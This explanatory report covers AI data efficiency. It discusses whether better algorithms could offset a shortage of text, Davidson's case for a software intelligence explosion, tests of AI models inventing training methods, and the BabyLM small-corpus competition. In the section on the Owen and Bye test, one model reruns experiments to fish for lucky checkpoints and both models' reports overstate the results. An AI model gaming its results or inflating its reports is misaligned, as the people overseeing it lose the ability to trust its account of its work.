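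EfficientZero V2 simulates 16 steps for each move it plays, so its 100,000 moves involve 1.6 million simulated ones. At the speed of the game, those would take 32 hours, not counting the work of revisiting past play. By Byrnes's way of counting, it is much less efficient than the two-hour figure suggests.

Knoche repeatedly acknowledges that methods like this save data by using more compute on each real experience. But Knoche thinks the brain does something similar, and cites hippocampal replay, in which brain cells repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences. If much of this happens during sleep, or too fast for people to notice, it takes little time away from sensory experience, and Byrnes's objection is much weaker. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run fast, unconscious simulations, but the discussion did not settle whether it does.

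The right count depends on the question. If the concern is running out of human-written text, only real data should count, since developers can train a model on the same text as often as they can afford. Finding out whether the brain has a better algorithm requires counting the imagined practice on both sides, and nobody knows how much of it a brain does.

### Eighteen years of life and thirty hours of driving

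Byrnes's other objection was that no known general-purpose program could go through something like a human childhood and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche replied that the remark about two decades of pretraining was aimed at a cruder argument than Byrnes's, and agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. In particular, researchers do not yet know how to train a model of the world that carries over well to new situations and keeps learning.

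Knoche disagrees that such a program would have saved Waymo and Tesla much work. Both companies already train their driving systems inside learned simulations, so Knoche thinks the problem is the limited size of the network that can fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters. Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving, but it would need more than a thousand times the car's memory.

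Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the 93,000 hours that a sixteen-year-old has been awake. So even if Knoche's imagined system worked, the two sides could still disagree about which learner was more efficient, depending on whether they counted only driving or all waking experience.

Byrnes rejects the size of the car's computer as an explanation but gives no reasons in the discussion. Researchers could test this by training a very large driving model in a data centre and letting it drive in a simulator, but neither participant in the discussion cites such an experiment. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo does not see more data and smarter models as a shortcut. This is weak evidence for either side, because Waymo benefits if rivals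 need as long as it did, and putting cars on the road safely takes more than learning to drive.

By the end of the exchange, both thought some algorithmic ideas were missing. They still disagreed about how unfamiliar those ideas will look and how much compute they will take. Knoche thinks training a human-level system will probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the single gaming chip in Byrnes's guess could supply, because most known ways to save data use more compute. He adds that he may be failing to imagine the alternatives.

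## The view that better algorithms will remove the need for more text

Byrnes and Knoche agree that some algorithmic ideas are missing. Others expect these ideas to be found quickly because they think AI will soon do the searching. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, makes the fullest case for this in his essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson accepts that with today's algorithms, automating the whole economy would take millions of recorded examples of every job. But he expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first, and then to design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

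### From automated research to a better learner

Davidson defines software progress as getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Forecasts of very fast AI progress extend this trend, so he thinks they don't rely on a growing supply of text. Researchers can also run more experiments without more text, since they can use the same data in each one.

The next step in the argument is that AI able to do AI research would speed up the trend. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research that produces better AI, could overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves very quickly this way without needing more chips. Davidson dates its start to when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress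 as its human researchers alone. The two have different strengths, so he guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour. If labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for the rest, progress would be about three times as fast, because the square root of ten is a little over three.

Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the speed-up.

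Davidson then points to people as proof that learning from little data is possible, so automated researchers would be looking for something that already exists. But people have evolved brains, working senses and other people to talk to, so their example doesn't show that a better algorithm could learn as much from the words alone.

### Does a learning algorithm carry over?

Davidson thinks people confuse a trained network with the procedure that trained it when they worry that an algorithm AI develops on computer tasks inside a data centre might be useless for anything else. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero procedure can train a network to play either game. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, began as a way to process text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections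 to recursive self-improvement*, adds that developers first refined reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models turned out to be useful in many other fields.

Davidson's most striking example is evolution. It shaped human learning for life on the savanna, without selecting for transfer to other tasks, and people now use the same learning ability for string theory. AI companies, by contrast, could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an awkward government computer system, and revise it until it does.

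The distinction between a network and its learning algorithm is sound, but an algorithm can work in a new field without being data-efficient there. AlphaZero needed millions of games to master chess. EfficientZero V2 did well at many Atari games but made almost no progress in Private Eye, where rewards are rare. An algorithm refined on tasks with quick, clear feedback might likewise need far more data for work whose results take months to appear. Davidson's tests would catch some of these failures if companies include tasks with slow feedback.

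### Four ways to get there

Davidson lists four routes to human-level data efficiency. The most direct is a better algorithm for training from scratch. He concedes it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far, and he is unsure whether this route will reach human level.

He has more hope for in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does. He thinks that to build up new concepts over a long job, a model would have to keep its intermediate thoughts as internal numbers instead of words, and this might take a design change as large as the transformer.

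The third route is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of a person. Davidson counts only the real-world data a system needs, so practice on material the system generates itself doesn't add to the total, however much of it there is. As with EfficientZero V2's simulated moves, this is the right way to count if the concern is a shortage of human-written text.

If these approaches all fail, automated researchers could search for a new paradigm, with many copies trying different ideas at once. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, says data efficiency will probably require new paradigms.

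Davidson expects some combination of the four routes to work, but his concession about the first weakens his argument more than he allows. If past software progress mostly saved compute, or came from better data, then extending the trend doesn't produce an algorithm that learns from less text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may have come from better data. If so, the case for human-level data efficiency depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

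### Two delays

Davidson expects two problems to slow the explosion. He calls the first a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. A technique that AI invents next year will have no such literature, and a handful of AI-written papers won't be enough, because models learn poorly from a few examples. AI may therefore match human researchers at existing methods but fall behind them at the methods it invents. Developers can have models write a large and varied body of practice material for each new technique, but that takes time and compute.

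The second problem is that developers have so far improved their data largely by drawing on what people can already do. They filter out poor text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and have models rebuild software that people have built. To get data better than the best human work, developers have to make it from scratch. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time and then train it to reach the same answer more quickly. Davidson thinks this will work, since it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, but he expects it to be slower than collecting what experts already know.

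He argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. In an example from Forethought's notes to the essay, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, these steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both would take 50% longer, but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

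This works because the example slows both steps by the same factor. Suppose that the steps would take times T1 and T2 without the bottleneck, and that the bottleneck multiplies them by k1 and k2. The second step is still shorter than the first if

k2/k1 < T1/T2

In Davidson's example T1/T2 is 4, so the second slowdown could be almost four times as severe as the first. But if the second step would have taken three and a half months instead of one, T1/T2 is only 1.14, and a second slowdown 15 per cent worse than the first would end the acceleration. The slowdown could well grow for a while, because only a few of the techniques in use would lack a human literature early on, but most would after several rounds. Davidson replies that this slowdown disappears once AI can learn well enough without such a literature. He would be surprised if the two delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

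That is a guess, as are the numbers on the other side. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want more experiments.

Compute may be a bigger obstacle than either delay. By definition, compute grows slowly during a software intelligence explosion, yet Knoche observed that most known ways of saving data use more of it. Some innovations also help only in very large training runs. Davidson wrote in September that this effect could plausibly block an explosion, though he classed it as a compute problem. By late November he thought the effect was probably small. He bases that judgement, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the figures.

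### Why the gap may not have to close

Patel also made an economic argument in June for tolerating poor data efficiency, saying that companies can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of uses. A person's education serves one person, whereas a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes. If DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens served ten billion conversations, each conversation's share would be 3,300 tokens, or about 2,500 words, which by Patel's estimate a person hears and reads in an hour and a quarter.

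The same reasoning applies to jobs. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in an occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would yield more than 300 years of experience. No human trainee needs nearly that much. But if the resulting model did the work of a million people, the recordings would amount to about 40 minutes of working time for each of those million.

Sharing the cost does not itself create more text, but it can pay for people to write or record new material. That helps with a skill that thousands of people practise and many customers want, but much less with knowledge that only one employee has. To learn what that employee knows, Davidson says, an AI would have to follow them around like an apprentice and learn from about as little as an apprentice does.

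Companies may also refuse to hand over their records. Davidson imagines three sandwich suppliers that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9, but if only two sold, it would earn $5 and the holdout could take $4 of that. Each supplier might therefore wait for the others to sell, even though all three could gain by selling together. He expects competition to overcome most such resistance, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

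### Whether AI can do the research without the missing ability

The essay assumes that AI will become an excellent researcher before it learns as efficiently as a person. One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that this is possible, because researchers need taste, or good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort. In a field that keeps changing, they have to update that judgement from a few recent results, which current models do badly.

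Davidson concedes that there is much less data showing good research taste than there is code, and that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. But he thinks AI could match human researchers overall while remaining worse at some of the work. People would keep doing the parts with little data as long as they were better at them. Without people, AI would rely on constant checking and very long reasoning, and would compensate for the inefficiency by working faster and in greater numbers. This is plausible for improving known methods, but inventing a new learning algorithm may depend more on the judgement that AI lacks.

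Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay cross-posted to the EA Forum, doubts that data efficiency will improve whenever it is needed. He considers the record of purely algorithmic improvements fairly weak. He also argues that the relevant data doesn't exist for most valuable tasks, so no gain in efficiency would help. For instance, the internet has plenty of advice on the board game Dominion, but he finds Claude poor at the game and thinks learning to write good advice is a bad way to learn to win.

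Reed also objects that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without real problems to try them on. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that pass SWE-bench, an automatically graded programming test. Patel replies that there are general measures that don't depend on any one method, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen or how well a model predicts text it did not train on.

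Patel's answer is good for language, because a developer can train two models on the same million words and see which has the lower loss. It is less convincing for running a company or negotiating a treaty, where a simulation may leave out whatever matters most. Davidson also accepts that AI will need real experience of such work. He expects companies to gather it in months, while Reed expects a long and expensive process of deploying AI throughout the economy.

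### Tests of AI as an inventor of training methods

AI can already apply existing training methods with little guidance, as *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (The Decoder) illustrates. Inventing a method is harder. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI can do it by asking two models to match a human invention they had never seen.

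The invention, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lets a model learn more from each failed attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives the model only a score. The new method also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, and training then teaches it to predict the better answer without the feedback. Davidson mentions this family of methods as a promising route to data efficiency, so the test is directly relevant to his argument.

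GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Fable 5 described some of its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Both models' reports overstated the results.

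Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. But this was a single successful invention that the evaluators had picked from a large field. Many human teams with the same instructions and budget might also have failed to match it.

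Results were much better when the problem had a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, including curating pretraining data and pretraining language models. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each run had up to 40 hours on one processor. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

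Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as that baseline with an estimated 2.3 times less compute (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. This advantage in compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

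The final scores give less support to such a forecast. Models are reaching a given result much faster, but their final performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Replacing a method that needs trillions of tokens probably depends more on the best result a model can reach than on how quickly it gets partway. The tasks were also deliberately easy to check, with quick feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret, so it is unclear whether any of the tasks rewarded learning from less text.

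Choosing what to work on seems harder for models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote in four areas of computer science. The models were fairly good at finding the broad directions but much worse at proposing the concrete approaches. This measures agreement with other researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. Agents now make progress on narrow research tasks in AI where success is easy to verify, but two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggest that they cannot yet handle more open-ended research.

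## What models learn from a hundred million words: the BabyLM results

The BabyLM competition, held yearly since 2023, is a public search for more data-efficient ways to train language models. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words and evaluate them on the same tests. The results show how much of a language models trained with known methods can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. The best entries distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones almost as well as people do, but they have little knowledge of the world.

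### The text and the rules

The Strict track allows 100 million words. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, which Warstadt and colleagues equate with what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a corpus for each track, which they rebuilt after the first round. The table lists the contents of the larger corpus in millions of words. The later figures come from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

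| Source | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (the CHILDES archive) | 4 | 29 |
| Adult conversation | 9 | 9 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | 0 |
| Children's books and stories | 9 | 26 |
| Other books | 9 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 10 | 0 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 | 15 |

More than half of each corpus is transcribed or scripted speech, but the text still differs greatly from what a child hears. A child hears a continuous stream of sound, mostly from people it can see, and can answer back. The words in a corpus are already separated and spelled, which makes learning easier for a model, but nobody replies to the model. The 2023 corpus also left out the children's side of the CHILDES conversations, so consecutive lines often had little to do with each other.

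Since 2024, teams have also been allowed to supply their own training text, and one winner in 2025 trained on no speech to children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for what a realistic corpus contains.

In the first round's Strict tracks, any helper program had to be trained on the same limited text as the main model. A team could train a teacher model on the BabyLM corpus and use it to train a student model, but could not use a teacher trained on web-scale text. In 2025, an interaction track let entrants use a pretrained teacher.

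The first two rounds set no limit on epochs. The organisers reasoned that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how memory works, since a child hears each sentence once. Since 2025, a Strict model may process at most a billion words, counting repeats, and a Strict-Small model 100 million, which allows ten passes over a full-sized corpus. The rules still do not cap compute, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so a team can use a bigger model or more computation per word.

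### What the tests measure

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. A typical pair would be "The pictures on the wall are crooked" and "The pictures on the wall is crooked". A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing scores 50 per cent. People choosing between the sentences score about 89 per cent, because even native speakers sometimes disagree with the answer key.

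A supplement applies the same method to conversation. For example, the reply to a question beginning "Can I" should begin with "You" and not "I".

BabyLM tests language understanding with tasks from two standard collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE. In one task, the model is given a statement such as "Three tall boys are playing soccer" and must decide whether "Some boys play sports" follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Each model first trains on labelled examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. The organisers had tried putting the tasks in a prompt instead, but their baseline models often did no better than chance.

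A test called MSGS measures which of two rules a model follows when both fit its training examples. For instance, the model might learn to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on whether the sentence has an adjective or on whether it contains the word "the". The test then uses "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", for which the two rules give different labels. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule (the adjective), and −1 means it always follows the superficial one (the word "the").

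In 2024, the competition added a test of world knowledge called EWoK. An item might describe Ann facing a piano and turning left, then check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the piano now being on her right or on her left.

The 2025 round added tests of how closely a model resembles a human learner:

- Reading: a word that the model finds improbable should also be one that people take longer to read.
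- Word learning: the order in which the model gets good at predicting words should match the order in which children learn them.
- Invented words: given a made-up verb such as "veed", the model should favour the same past tense that people do, whether "veeded", "ved" or "vode".

### The 2023 round and the claim about Llama 2

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, 118 of them in the 10-million-word track. ELC-BERT, from Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both Strict tracks. It is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one.

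For comparison, the organisers ran the same tests on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Their table of results is the source of these figures and of the widely repeated claim that a BabyLM entry beat Llama 2.

| Model and training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
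| ELC-BERT, 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Best baseline, 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT, 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline, 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The claim is true of the weighted total, in which BLiMP and its supplement count for 50 per cent, GLUE for 30 per cent and MSGS for 20 per cent. But the lead of 0.03 comes entirely from MSGS, which contributes 0.042, and without it Llama 2 would finish one or two points ahead. The two models differ by a single point on BLiMP, and Llama 2 is clearly better on language understanding, even though the organisers only prompted it on those tasks, whereas they fine-tuned the entries.

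The tests also suited the small models. The organisers removed every item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, so Llama 2 got no credit for its much larger vocabulary. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn from 100 million words to recognise grammatical English about as well as one trained on roughly 15,000 times as much text, but not that ELC-BERT could match Llama 2's other uses, such as writing an essay or answering questions about history.

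ELC-BERT also went through its training text far more often than any child could. It made over 450 passes through the larger corpus, or about 45 billion words, and over 2,000 passes through the smaller one. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries. Most of the benefit of repetition therefore came in the first 20 passes, but ELC-BERT would not have won without the rest.

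ELC-BERT was built on LTG-BERT, a network that combined four modest changes to the transformer. The easiest to interpret is disentangled attention, which lets the network process a word's identity separately from its position in the sentence. That could help it learn roles such as subject and object, which depend on position. ELC-BERT added a fifth change, feeding each layer a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, but this made almost no difference in the 20-epoch experiment.

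A third track, Loose, allowed unlimited non-linguistic data. The winner, Contextualizer, mostly relied on rearranging its text. It cut the corpus into chunks and combined each one with chunks from elsewhere in the corpus 40 times, which produced as many training examples as a corpus of 4 billion words. This worked better than training on the original text 40 times. The model scored 0.86 on BLiMP, about three points below people.

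### GPT-BERT and the 2024 round

The second round had 31 submissions, and GPT-BERT won both text tracks. It combines the two usual ways of training a language model, which normally need separate networks.

In next-word prediction, the method behind GPT, a network learns from every word in a sentence but can use only the earlier words to predict each one. For example, when it predicts "milk" in "The girl poured the milk into the glass", it can't use "into the glass".

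In masked prediction, the method behind BERT, the training program hides a few words of a text, such as "milk". The network reads the remaining words on both sides of each gap and predicts the missing word at that position. It can use "into the glass" to infer that the missing word is something one can pour, but it learns only from predicting the hidden words.

The two methods cannot be combined unchanged because they predict the same word at different positions. The next-word method predicts "milk" one position earlier, at "the", while the masked method predicts it at the gap. GPT-BERT moves the masked prediction back by one position, so the network also predicts the hidden "milk" at "the". In both exercises, the network now predicts the next word at each position, so one network with a single set of parameters can do both. The only difference is how much of the sentence it can use.

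Training mixes next-word prediction with gap-filling and adjusts the shared parameters to reduce the loss on both. The finished model can write text from left to right or use a whole sentence to fill a gap. This probably helps when data is limited partly because the gaps change on each pass, so the model gets new exercises from the same text, while next-word prediction still trains it on every word.

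*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT scored about 86 per cent on BLiMP, a test of grammar, which was within 2.5 points of the human score. It scored close to chance on world knowledge, so it had learned very little about the situations that its sentences describe.

GPT-BERT's training text was also less childlike than the size of the corpus suggests. A third came from BabyLM, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles and stories written by a large language model. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about a tenth of the mixture was speech to children. The rules allowed this 100-million-word mixture, but the model that wrote the Cosmopedia text was trained on far more words, and it may have passed on some of what it had learned by writing unusually clear explanations.

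In 2024, models that used more compute generally did better, and more passes over the training data improved scores. This favored teams with more hardware, which was one reason for the later limit of ten passes.

### The 2025 round under a ten-pass limit

The third round was smaller, with 12 competition papers and 32 models. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit, using only the BabyLM corpus, and entered it as a baseline alongside a plain copy of GPT-2. The table shows selected scores out of 100. "Language tests" is the average for grammar, understanding, world knowledge and similar tasks. "Fit to people" is the average for reading, word learning and invented words.

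| Model | Words | Language tests | Fit to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, equal mix (baseline) | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple Diffusion | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| CLASS-IT | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mix (baseline) | 10 million | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| MoEP | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
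| GPT-2 (baseline) | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 |

Simple Diffusion won the language-test prize in the 100-million-word track, but it scored more than four points below GPT-BERT, which was ineligible because it was a baseline. CLASS-IT, which won the same track's prize for fit to people, also scored below GPT-BERT. With 10 million words, the entries did a little better. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which hides the words the model finds hardest to predict instead of random ones, beat GPT-BERT by one point. MoEP, which divides its work among several specialised parts of the network, had by far the best fit to people, mostly because it learned words in an order more like children's.

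Progress on the BabyLM tests had slowed by 2025. At 100 million words, no team that year improved on GPT-BERT, a method from 2024, and the teams had fewer passes over the training data than GPT-BERT had originally used.

The baselines show how much text better methods can save. GPT-BERT scored 57.3 with 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 55.4 with 100 million, and both models read their corpus ten times. By this measure, better training more than made up for having a tenth of the text. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's advantage, because the organisers deliberately trained GPT-2 in a simple way. It also doesn't show which of GPT-BERT's ingredients produced the gain. With 100 million words, a version that spent nearly all its training on next-word prediction scored 62.0, and one that spent nearly all of it on filling gaps scored 63.0, so the exact balance between the two hardly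 matters.

When all entrants were limited to ten passes over their training data, more compute no longer correlated with better scores in either text track. This suggests that much of the advantage of compute in 2024 came from training on the same text more times.

In one BabyLM track, models with better language scores did not fit people more closely. AMLM-Hard-Decay had the track's best language score and one of its worst fits to people, while MoEP had the reverse. The organisers found that the two kinds of score rose together in every track except this one. Even the best fit is weak, since the fit scores are mainly correlations, scaled so that a perfect match would be 100.

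The organisers also tested the models repeatedly during training. Grammar scores rose steadily as the models trained on more text. The models' choices of past tense for invented verbs did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to resemble people's choices. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have been memorising verbs, or applying one ending too widely, before they learned the general pattern. The match with human reading times barely depended on the amount of training text.

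### The 2026 round

The fourth round is part of a workshop at EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, and its theme is "Going beyond English". BabyLM (2026) added a track in which entrants train one model on English, Dutch and Chinese. They can divide 100 million tokens among the languages as they like, with an adjustment because the same content takes more bytes in some writing systems. The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), which aims to provide the equivalent of 100 million English words in each of 45 languages. Pictures and teacher models no longer have their own tracks, but teams can use them in the Strict tracks if they stay within the limits.

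The results so far come from leaderboard snapshots and individual entrants' papers, not from a report on the whole round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on 6 May was 80.75 per cent. That is below earlier winners' scores, but it was an interim figure. The paper's own model learned from French alone and scored 85.97 per cent on a test of Quebec French, so small models can also learn a good deal of grammar in another language. The two tests have different items, so their scores do not show which model is better.

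Another entry, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), trained a network on structured data other than language before training it on language. This lowered the loss on language but did not reliably improve scores on linguistic tests. The result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as Slowrun, which fixes the data at about the same scale but measures only loss.

### Simple sentences first

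The most popular idea in BabyLM has been curriculum learning, or training on easy material before hard material. It sounds like how adults teach children, and a 1993 experiment by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman gave it some support. A small network learned sentences with embedded clauses only if it began with simple sentences or a limited memory. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried this with more realistic text and found no benefit. Holding back complex sentences could even slow learning.

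Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried a curriculum, ordering training sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or the probability another model assigned them. Most saw no consistent improvement. One team, CLIMB, systematically compared many such schemes and won an award from the organisers for its convincing negative result.

*Language Exposure Matters* (2026), from that year's BabyLM round, compared two models trained on the same 100 million tokens. One trained on 40 million tokens of Dutch and then on 20 million each of Dutch, English and Chinese. The other, trained on the tokens in random order, had the higher average score across the three languages and was the best model in the study.

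The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes an exception. In 2024 Suchir Salhan of the University of Cambridge and colleagues left the sentences in any order but changed which words they hid. Their model first had to fill in nouns and verbs, and later determiners, conjunctions and adjectives, following theories of how children acquire language. This improved the results significantly in several languages. Some methods that use the model's errors to choose what it trains on next have also helped, including AMLM-Hard-Decay. Having a person order the sentences in advance by how difficult they look seems to fail.

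Simpler text does not reliably help either. An earlier study found that models learned more from speech to children than from the same amount of adult text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Wikipedia as the adult text, in English, French and German, and with both next-word and masked prediction. Speech to children gave the models no consistent advantage on three grammar tests. If the way parents talk helps children learn quickly, these models do not benefit from it in the same way.

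### Pictures and teachers

Adding pictures has done even less for the scores. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' models in the text-and-image track. In 2025 only one team entered the track, and its model, BitMar, scored 49.0 on the language tests and 26.7 on the visual ones. The organisers' two models scored about 55 and 50. On language they did no better than the plain GPT-2 trained on text alone.

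This is weak evidence about whether seeing helps a child learn language. Captioned photographs from the web are not much like hearing someone say "cup" while handing over a cup. Half the words in that track's corpus came from captions, which replaced more varied language. Entrants also had to use image data that another network had already processed, and one of the award-winning papers in 2025 argued that this limited what they could achieve. Experiments with head-mounted cameras come closer to a child's experience.

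The interaction track tested another explanation for why children learn language quickly, which is that they get replies suited to what they have just said. Entrants could use a Llama model with up to 8 billion parameters as a teacher to correct or grade the student model's writing. The student could not have access to the teacher's internal numbers or word probabilities. It could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million itself.

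The winner, BLM, had the student complete stories. The teacher graded each one for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning made well-graded completions more likely. BLM scored 54.4 on the language tests, just above the 54.1 of the organisers' own interactive model but below the 55.4 of the plain GPT-2. It fit people slightly better than GPT-2 did, scoring 20.8 against 17.1. The organisers concluded that interaction does not yet work as well as training on ordinary text. But a grade for a whole story contains much less information than the story itself, and it is less specific than the help a parent gives a child by supplying a missing word.

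### How much of the gap is left

Little of the 250,000-fold gap in text remains for recognising grammatical English. A model trained on 100 million words scores within three points of people, and one trained on 10 million scores within about nine. The gap in total words processed, counting repeats, is smaller but remains, because the models train on the same text at least ten times, and the 2023 winner did so hundreds of times.

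That conclusion depends on how well BLiMP measures grammar. Bazin and colleagues collect several objections to the test. A person can tell that a single sentence is wrong, while the model only has to rank two. The probability of a sentence also depends heavily on its meaning, so a model could sometimes choose correctly for reasons other than grammar. The organisers reply that linguists designed such pairs to reveal grammatical knowledge, and nearly all their leading models followed linguistic rules more than superficial ones on MSGS. It seems fair to conclude that the models learned real grammatical patterns, but probably not that their command of English grammar is close to an adult's.

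One study shows that a model can fit its training text and still generalize from it incorrectly. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and examined how they handled yes-or-no questions. To turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who always moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Has the boy who talked can read?" Both rules work for short sentences like "The boy can read", which are most of what a small child hears. Children hardly ever move the wrong verb, but the networks' behaviour was closer to the wrong rule than to the right one.

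The BabyLM entries did better on related material. Wilcox and colleagues separately scored the BLiMP items that linguists have used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, including items on this kind of question. The models did about as well on these as on the rest. They were trained on up to ten times as much text as Yedetore's networks, much of it written and with longer sentences, which may have given them enough evidence to learn the right rule. Four-year-olds learn it without reading any such text.

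The gap between models and children is also large in conversation. People normally expect an answer to be true, relevant and about as informative as the question requires, expectations that the philosopher Paul Grice called maxims. A child can tell that "I have two brothers" is an odd answer to "Where is the milk?" Raha Askari and colleagues tested whether small models can distinguish answers that follow the maxims from those that break them. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words were still well behind children.

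Scores on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, have hardly improved. In 2025 they stayed between about 47 and 58 per cent throughout training, where 50 is chance. This may be partly because the training text doesn't contain the answers. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 5 billion parameters solely on a corpus of 88 billion tokens, filtered to what American schools teach up to the fifth grade. Larger models, further training and examples in the prompt all improved performance on material from those grades, but none helped much with anything more advanced. The corpus was more than 600 times the size of BabyLM's, so better methods alone are unlikely to give a model knowledge that its text leaves out. But EWoK covers everyday matters that a child picks up without reading.

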